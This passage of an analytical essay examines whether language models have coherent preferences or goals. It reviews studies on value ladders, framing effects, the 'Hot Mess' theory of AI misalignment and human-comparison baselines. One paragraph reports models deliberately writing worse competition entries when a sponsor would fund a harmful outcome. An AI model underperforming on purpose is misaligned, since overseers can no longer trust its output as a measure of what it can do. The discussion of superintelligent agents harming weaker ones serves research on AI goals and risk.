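If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested this by turning 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues into "value ladders" of seven versions each, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should not become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves.

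As an outcome improved, the model's preference for it rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5 percent of cases, averaged across 16 model configurations. But when the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they agreed with the intended order 97 percent of the time.

A mixture of consistent rankings can't easily explain this. Any ranking that puts version 5 above version 4, and version 4 above some other statement, must also put version 5 above that statement. So if 98 percent of a model's answers favor version 5 over version 4, the triangle inequality implies that version 5's win rate against any other statement can be at most 2 percentage points below version 4's. A larger drop would be evidence against a mixture of consistent rankings as well as against a single chooser.

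Some of the drops may be small, since one stray answer out of 20 is enough to make a ladder fail. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects the outcome no matter how good it becomes gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80 percent, but was the least likely to show a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's preferences to six models and asked for dollar amounts instead of yes-or-no choices. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both rooms cost $150. If a researcher asks how much more the second room could cost before the user would be indifferent between the two, the model's answer should be $60.

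Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate runs and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces random variation but not a lasting disagreement between the two kinds of question. In all six models, no single utility function could account for the averages. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored different offers.

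Treating the runs as a population doesn't help here. Suppose half the runs value the two rooms at $200 and $260, and the other half value them at $100 and $300. The average values are $150 and $280, a difference of $130. If each run is consistent, half will say that the second room could cost $60 more and half will say $200 more, which also averages $130. Average dollar values from consistent runs always agree in this way, as long as the mix of runs doesn't depend on the question. The method of asking must therefore have changed the models' answers. (These were judgments about a user's preferences, so they show less about any preferences of the model's own.)

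As a delayed reward rises, any consistent chooser with a precise cutoff would switch from taking money now to waiting at some dollar amount. Switching back as the reward kept rising would be inconsistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that raising a delayed reward by $1 could reverse a model's choice, and treats this as a sign that the model lacks a coherent preference function. But a single reversal does not show inconsistency, because a consistent chooser would also switch once.

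### Giving the same model both frames

The best argument for treating a model as one chooser is that researchers can present both frames to the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, from the same starting state. A new run doesn't remember the first wording, as a person would. Researchers can therefore estimate, as precisely as they like, how likely the model is to take the sure option under each wording. In studies of people, researchers usually have only one answer from each person, so they can only put limits on how many would switch.

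Before they read the question, runs of the same model have no preferences that distinguish one from another. So although each run sees only one frame, there is no hidden fact about what that run would have said under the other. A researcher could reuse the same random numbers for both frames, but whether the two answers matched would then depend partly on how the software turns random numbers into words.

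The spread of answers across runs also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Suppose a model answers in one word and gives A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent. It will choose A in about 60 percent of runs at the standard setting and in practically all runs at a temperature of zero. A researcher can therefore make the apparent minority that chooses B disappear without changing the model's weights, which isn't possible with a human population.

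Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, compared the effect of changing the frame with ordinary variation between runs. This is the study of high-stakes advice mentioned earlier. In a follow-up with three models and 32 scenarios, the researchers reworded the questions as a user might ask them and ran each version three times:

| Runs compared | Share with different recommendations |
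|---|---|
| Same frame | 7% |
| Different frames | 34% |

Repeating a question is the baseline proposed earlier for people, but memory can't distort it here. The extra 27 points would appear if the frame fully determined the recommendation in 27 percent of cases and had no effect in the rest. When the prompt stated both probabilities, such as an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of failure, changing the frame altered the recommendation only 7 percent of the time. The low rate of disagreement within a frame also means that the runs are nearly identical for most of these questions.

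A model's choices can hide part of a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In the original disease problem, Jev chose the sure program in all 500 responses when the wording described gains and in 97 percent when it described losses. But the average probability it gave the gamble was 34 points higher with the loss wording, rising from roughly 5 percent to 40 percent. This rarely changed Jev's choice because it always selects the option with the higher probability. If its choices had been drawn at random using those probabilities, the framing effect would have been 34 points instead of 3.

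The direction of the effect also depended on the story. In an edited version of the problem, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, and Jev chose the sure option every time. Both results are direct observations of one model, but they don't show that Jev generally takes more risks when outcomes are described as losses.

### Three units for claims about goals

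Whether runs count as one chooser depends on the claim. Three units are useful:

| Claim | Unit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent will pursue its goal consistently during a task | One run | Several related choices in the same conversation |
| An assistant's goals or advice depend on how someone words the question | One model under one prompt | Many new runs with each wording and everything else fixed |
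| A model has goals that it brings to any task | One model across prompts and personas | Similar preferences under many instructions and roles, and behavior that fits them |

A money pump, for example, exploits a single agent that makes a series of trades. In the transitivity studies above, each run made only one choice, so their percentages can't show how often an agent would lose money this way. An agent that can see its earlier trades might stay consistent with them, as people often do, or it might follow a different ranking at each step.

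For claims about wording, the right unit is the model under a given prompt, and pooling runs is not a fallacy. If changing only the frame in a prompt changes the probability of an answer, the model under that prompt is sensitive to the frame, even though no single run included both versions.

The broadest claims need the most evidence, because the same weights can simulate many characters. Mazeika and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and calculated a separate set of utilities for each. Utilities that fit well under one prompt may therefore describe a character rather than the model's lasting goals. In Bose's experiment, describing the model as skeptical reversed its framing effect.

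Preferences that held up across prompts would still not be enough to establish a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of each of seven models. The rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices that were not used to fit them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

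If the rankings reflected goals that motivate a model, it should have written better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred those entries only 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct instruction to try hard won 77 percent of the time. They may not have treated the prize as real, but they didn't ignore it. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, they wrote worse entries than with no sponsor and won only about 40 percent of the comparisons.

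## What human averages can and cannot show about AI coherence

Arguments about whether AI systems have goals often use people as the standard. They do so in at least three ways:

- People are incoherent and still have goals, so an incoherent AI may have goals too.
- An AI that is less coherent than people doesn't have goals.
- An AI that is more coherent than people is closer to being a single, unified agent.

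To argue that an incoherent AI may have goals, we only need to know that some incoherent people have goals. The other two arguments depend on how much coherence varies from person to person, which group percentages don't show.

### People who are incoherent and have goals

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, describes people as "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior". He points out that the fear of a superintelligent AI relentlessly pursuing one wrong goal assumes "supercoherence", or behavior much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He instead expects AI to become less coherent as it gets smarter. Anthropic's summary of a follow-up study likewise suggests that AI failures may resemble everyday human ones, with no consistent aim behind them.

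Sohl-Dickstein finds this fairly reassuring, but the comparison with people also supports a less reassuring argument:

1. Some people make incoherent choices.
2. Those people have goals.
3. So incoherence doesn't rule out having goals.
4. So an AI's incoherence doesn't show that it has no goals.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Randomized framing experiments show that some people switch, and in the marble lotteries most students chose the better lottery in one version and the worse one in the other. The second premise hardly needs an experiment, since a student who picks the worse lottery may still be saving for a car or working toward a degree. However, the conclusion is only that an incoherent AI may have goals, and it is less convincing for an AI that is far more incoherent than any person.

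An incoherent agent can still do harm. According to a comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein's essay assumes that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. This is hard to believe given the essay's own rankings, which place smarter creatures below simpler ones in coherence, because people often harm simpler creatures. Another commenter, on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, grants that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a person, but notes that a young civilization of orcas would still be much safer living next to the worm.

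Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether language models think. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) responds to Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that a language model would be rational if it could think, but that its inferences would be bad because it would be drawing conclusions about the world from beliefs about patterns of words. They conclude that language models don't think. The response is that anyone who calls a model irrational has already granted that it thinks, because only something that thinks can be irrational. A skeptic can avoid this by calling the model's answers non-rational, as we would with a broken calculator that gives two answers to the same sum. Comparing models with people doesn't settle which description is right.

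### Being less coherent than people

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) notes that trivial changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's response, whereas people tolerate such changes. Partly for this reason, and partly because of how models learn from text, Lin concludes that a model, unlike a person, has no opinions or beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar worry, which they attribute to Shanahan and others. If a slight rewording makes a model behave very differently, its behavior is hard to see as a range of ways to reach one goal. They call this instability "potentially the most serious threat to LLM folk psychology", where folk psychology means explaining behavior by beliefs, desires and intentions.

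With people as the standard, the argument is:

1. A system has goals only if it is at least as coherent as people.
2. This AI is less coherent than people.
3. So this AI has no goals.

If "people" means the average person, the first premise is false, because it implies that everyone below the average has no goals. A more reasonable version would set the threshold at the least coherent people who clearly have goals. But then the second premise is a claim about the bottom of the human range, and a pool's percentages provide little evidence about that. Even an AI less coherent than everyone in the sample might have goals, though we would have no human example of goals at that level of incoherence.

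The comparison also depends on which changes of wording we test. Some change people's answers too, as the disease problem shows. Lin's evidence includes studies in which typos changed models' answers to surveys, but typos probably affect people much less. A model could therefore be less coherent than almost everyone when tested with typos, yet more coherent than most people when tested with different frames.

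Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies that don't depend on how coherent people are. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so contradictions between conversations are like disagreements between people. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply could explain away any inconsistency unless it predicts which answers will change. If the goal is to please the user, for instance, the model's answers should move toward whatever the wording suggests the user wants to hear.

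Sohl-Dickstein's evidence that AI is less coherent than living things comes from a survey of scientists he knew. They listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations. Five of them ranked the entities by intelligence, six others ranked them by coherence, and he averaged the rankings. AI models were ranked far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

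The scientists judged reputations rather than counting contradictory choices. They also disagreed widely about coherence, and no one ranked the entities on both qualities, so the average relation between intelligence and coherence may not reflect each scientist's view. Sohl-Dickstein treats the survey as a pilot and says the raters may have understood the question differently.

### Being more coherent than people

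The opposite comparison appears in arguments that AI systems are becoming unified agents:

1. The more coherent a system's choices are, the better a single set of goals describes it.
2. This AI is more coherent than people.
3. So a single set of goals describes this AI better than it describes people.

Mazeika and colleagues make the closest argument to this. They find that coherence grows with model size and conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". Their evidence compares larger models with smaller ones, though a reader might be tempted to extend the comparison to people. They also treat a model's growing confidence in its choices as a sign that it ranks more of the options. Pooling people's answers would lower their scores on this measure, as it does for decisiveness.

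The average is also the wrong standard for showing that an AI is more coherent than people, because an AI can beat the average and still be less coherent than many individuals. Sohl-Dickstein's definition of supercoherence avoids this problem by requiring an AI to be more coherent than every human, but many tests are too easy to show that. On the disease problem, for example, 72 percent of Princeton students gave matching answers, and no AI could have done better than those students. A test of supercoherence would need to be long or difficult enough that no human gets a perfect score.

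The first premise is doubtful too. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to everything, would count as extremely coherent. Coherence is better evidence of goals when the choices are varied and the system also acts on them.

In the writing competition described earlier, models with coherent preferences didn't write better for prizes they ranked highly. One reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the competition, suggests that the models could tell it was fake. The reply is that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

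### Incoherence as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Sohl-Dickstein's theory on models' actual answers. They divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Their main measure is

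error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among the Qwen3 models, that share fell with model size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

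Because error-incoherence is a share, a model can become more "incoherent" while its answers vary less. Here is an invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Larger model | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

The larger model's answers have a fifth as much variance, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the same objection, and argues that a superintelligence that completely dominated people could still count as more incoherent than they are. A reply on behalf of the "Hot Mess" paper agreed that the word "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

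Error-incoherence also does not measure coherence in the sense of agreement among choices. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, and a model always answers 90 under one wording and 110 under another. If we measure error-incoherence separately for each wording, it is zero, even though the model contradicts itself whenever the wording changes.

Hägele and colleagues' only data about people are the rankings from Sohl-Dickstein's survey. If a researcher added a human baseline by calculating error-incoherence from one answer per person, people would look too incoherent. Suppose the correct answer is 100, and half of a group always answers 90 while the other half always answers 110. Each person's error comes entirely from bias, so each has an error-incoherence of zero. But the group's average answer is 100, so the pooled answers have no bias and an error-incoherence of 100 percent.

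### A person-level benchmark

A person-level benchmark would give each person a consistency score and show where the model falls among those scores. In 2023, Chen and colleagues did something close to this with an older GPT model. They gave the model and human participants budget choices like those described earlier, and scored each person's choices. The budget task is limited as a benchmark because most people are so consistent on it that it barely distinguishes them. It also tests whether choices fit together rather than whether wording changes them.

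Mazeika and colleagues group that study with two from 2024, by Raman and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, as evidence that models can act rationally in narrow tasks. More recently, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues inferred the preferences that best explain a model's choices, then tested how those preferences respond when they reworded the problem, gave the model a persona or directly altered its internal states. A human benchmark would need comparable detail about individual people.

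For framing, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 20 problems, each with two wordings that describe the same outcomes. Include some, like the marble lotteries, in which people don't easily recognize that the two versions are the same.
2. Ask each person all 20 problems in four sessions, several weeks apart. Each person sees each wording of each problem twice, which makes 80 answers.
3. Count how often each person's answer changes when the wording changes, and how often it changes when the wording stays the same.
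4. Give the model the same problems, using a new run for every answer. Draw one set of 80 answers, score it as if it came from one person, and repeat this many times to find the model's typical score.
5. Publish the whole distribution of human scores, with an estimate of how much of the spread is measurement error, and mark the model's place in it.

Suppose that half the people switch answers on 1 of the 20 problems when the wording changes, and the other half switch on 11. The average is 6. A model that switches on 6 problems matches the average but differs from every person in the sample by 5 switches. Reporting that the model is at the 50th percentile would be accurate but would hide this difference, so the benchmark should show the whole distribution.

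Comparing a model with the human average can also lead to the wrong conclusion in the arguments about goals. A model that switches on 8 problems is less coherent than the average person but more coherent than half the sample. If all those people have goals, the model's score is no evidence that it lacks them. A model that switches on 4 problems is more coherent than the average person but less coherent than the other half of the sample, so it is far from supercoherent.

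Repeating each wording gives the baseline for random switching described earlier. Someone who answers at random would switch on about 10 of the 20 problems, so the people who switch on 11 may not be responding to the wording. If their answers change on only one problem when the wording stays the same, the wording better explains their switching. The model's score is ambiguous in the same way, because the model might always switch on the same 6 problems or have a 30 percent chance of switching on each of the 20.

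The pooled percentages for these people wouldn't even reveal the average of 6, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

### Matching a sample but not its members

Other researchers ask models to imitate people, usually so that simulated participants can stand in for real ones. Lin criticizes this practice and calls one of its assumptions, that a language model responds as the average person would, the "average human fallacy". Developers train models to be accurate and helpful, often more so than people are. The text models learn from overrepresents some groups, and models tend to understate the differences within a group. Even a model that matched the average perfectly might not behave like any individual, which is a problem both for replacing human participants, Lin's concern, and for measuring coherence.

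Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested how well models emulate human choices at the group and individual levels. First, 1,100 people chatted with a bot and then made one of three decisions, about a safety budget, an investment or a teaching job. Some read that one option was the status quo (for instance, that they already worked at College A), some read that the alternative was, and others read a neutral version. The researchers then gave four OpenAI models each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision, and asked them to answer as that person.

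GPT-4.1 was the best at predicting individuals' choices, with a precision of 0.685. Precision fell only slightly when the researchers replaced what the participants had said with random text, so the models were using little of what made each person different. The published counts show that always guessing the most common choice for each version of the decision would have been right for 767 of the 1,100 people, or 70 percent. If precision here means the share of correct predictions, that is about as good as GPT-4.1. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the model had learned how people in general tend to choose, but not how a particular person would.

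They also report that GPT-4.1 reproduced the status quo bias of the sample. With the two more neutral prompts, it showed a bias in the four comparisons where people did, and none in the two where people didn't. But this match is doubtful, because the paper seems to measure the bias incorrectly. Here are the human choices after the simpler of two kinds of conversation:

| Option | Share choosing it when it was the status quo | Share choosing it when the alternative was |
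|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of the budget for car safety | 51% | 14% |
| Moderate-risk investment | 74% | 22% |
| Job at College A | 70% | 53% |

The investment decision has the largest shift, 52 points, yet the paper counts it as showing no bias. The paper's effect sizes appear to compare the share of people who kept one option when it was the status quo with the share who kept the other option when that was the status quo. For the investments, these shares were 74 and 78 percent, so the calculated effect was close to zero even though people strongly favored whichever investment they already had.

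By this measure, someone who always chose College A, wherever they already worked, would get the highest possible bias score, 3.14. GPT-4.1 scored about 2.78 on the college decision, compared with 0.46 for people, but the model may simply have preferred College A.

Each participant also saw only one version of a decision, so the study can't show whether the models could identify which people would switch their choice between versions.

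In a larger study, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people six decisions, including three framing problems. Results varied by problem, but in several the models' predictions were significantly more accurate when they had the earlier conversation. So the conversation may sometimes give the models information about the individual. They also warn that a model that always picks the biased option could predict many individuals correctly while misrepresenting how the group's answers are distributed.

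A model can also make the opposite mistake. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated players the measured traits of a real person, such as patience and altruism. The players played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When GPT-4o decided whether to accept, giving it 21 traits per player reduced the distance between its answers and the human distribution by about two-thirds.

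The human answers came from a different group of people, as Kitadai and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could check whether each simulated player behaved like the person it was based on. If one person would accept an offer of 20 coins and another would reject it, a simulation that swapped their answers would be wrong about both people but still match the distribution perfectly.

### When an average is enough

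Someone choosing an adviser may not care whether an AI has goals or resembles any particular person. Suppose a hospital must choose between a model and whichever doctor is on duty, and every change of advice due to wording does the same amount of harm. The average number of changes is then the right figure to compare. If half the doctors change their advice on 1 of 20 problems and the other half on 11, a model that changes its advice on 6 is as good as the doctors on average.

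This is a good objection to demanding the full distribution for every purpose. But the hospital needs the average of the doctors' individual scores, and it can't get that from a study in which each doctor saw only one wording. It would also need more than the average if it could choose which doctors to employ, or if harm didn't rise steadily with the number of switches. For example, if the hospital considered anything above a certain number of switches unsafe, half the doctors would pass whether that limit was 2 or 10, but the model would pass only if it was 10.

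The pooled gap is the best figure for some decisions, such as when the hospital wants to know how rewording a form will affect the number of operations. Among 100 doctors who each advise one patient, 20 might switch to recommending surgery and 10 might switch away from it, a net increase of 10 recommendations. If the same model advised all 100 patients and the new wording reliably changed its answer from radiation to surgery, the increase would be 100. The hospital can plan for either increase without knowing which doctors switched.

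The cause of the switches also matters, because users can reduce some kinds by asking again. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A user can average out random changes in a model's advice, but if the wording causes the change, repeating the same question won't help, and the user would have to ask it both ways. If the model recommends the wrong treatment under both wordings, its advice will be consistent but still harmful.
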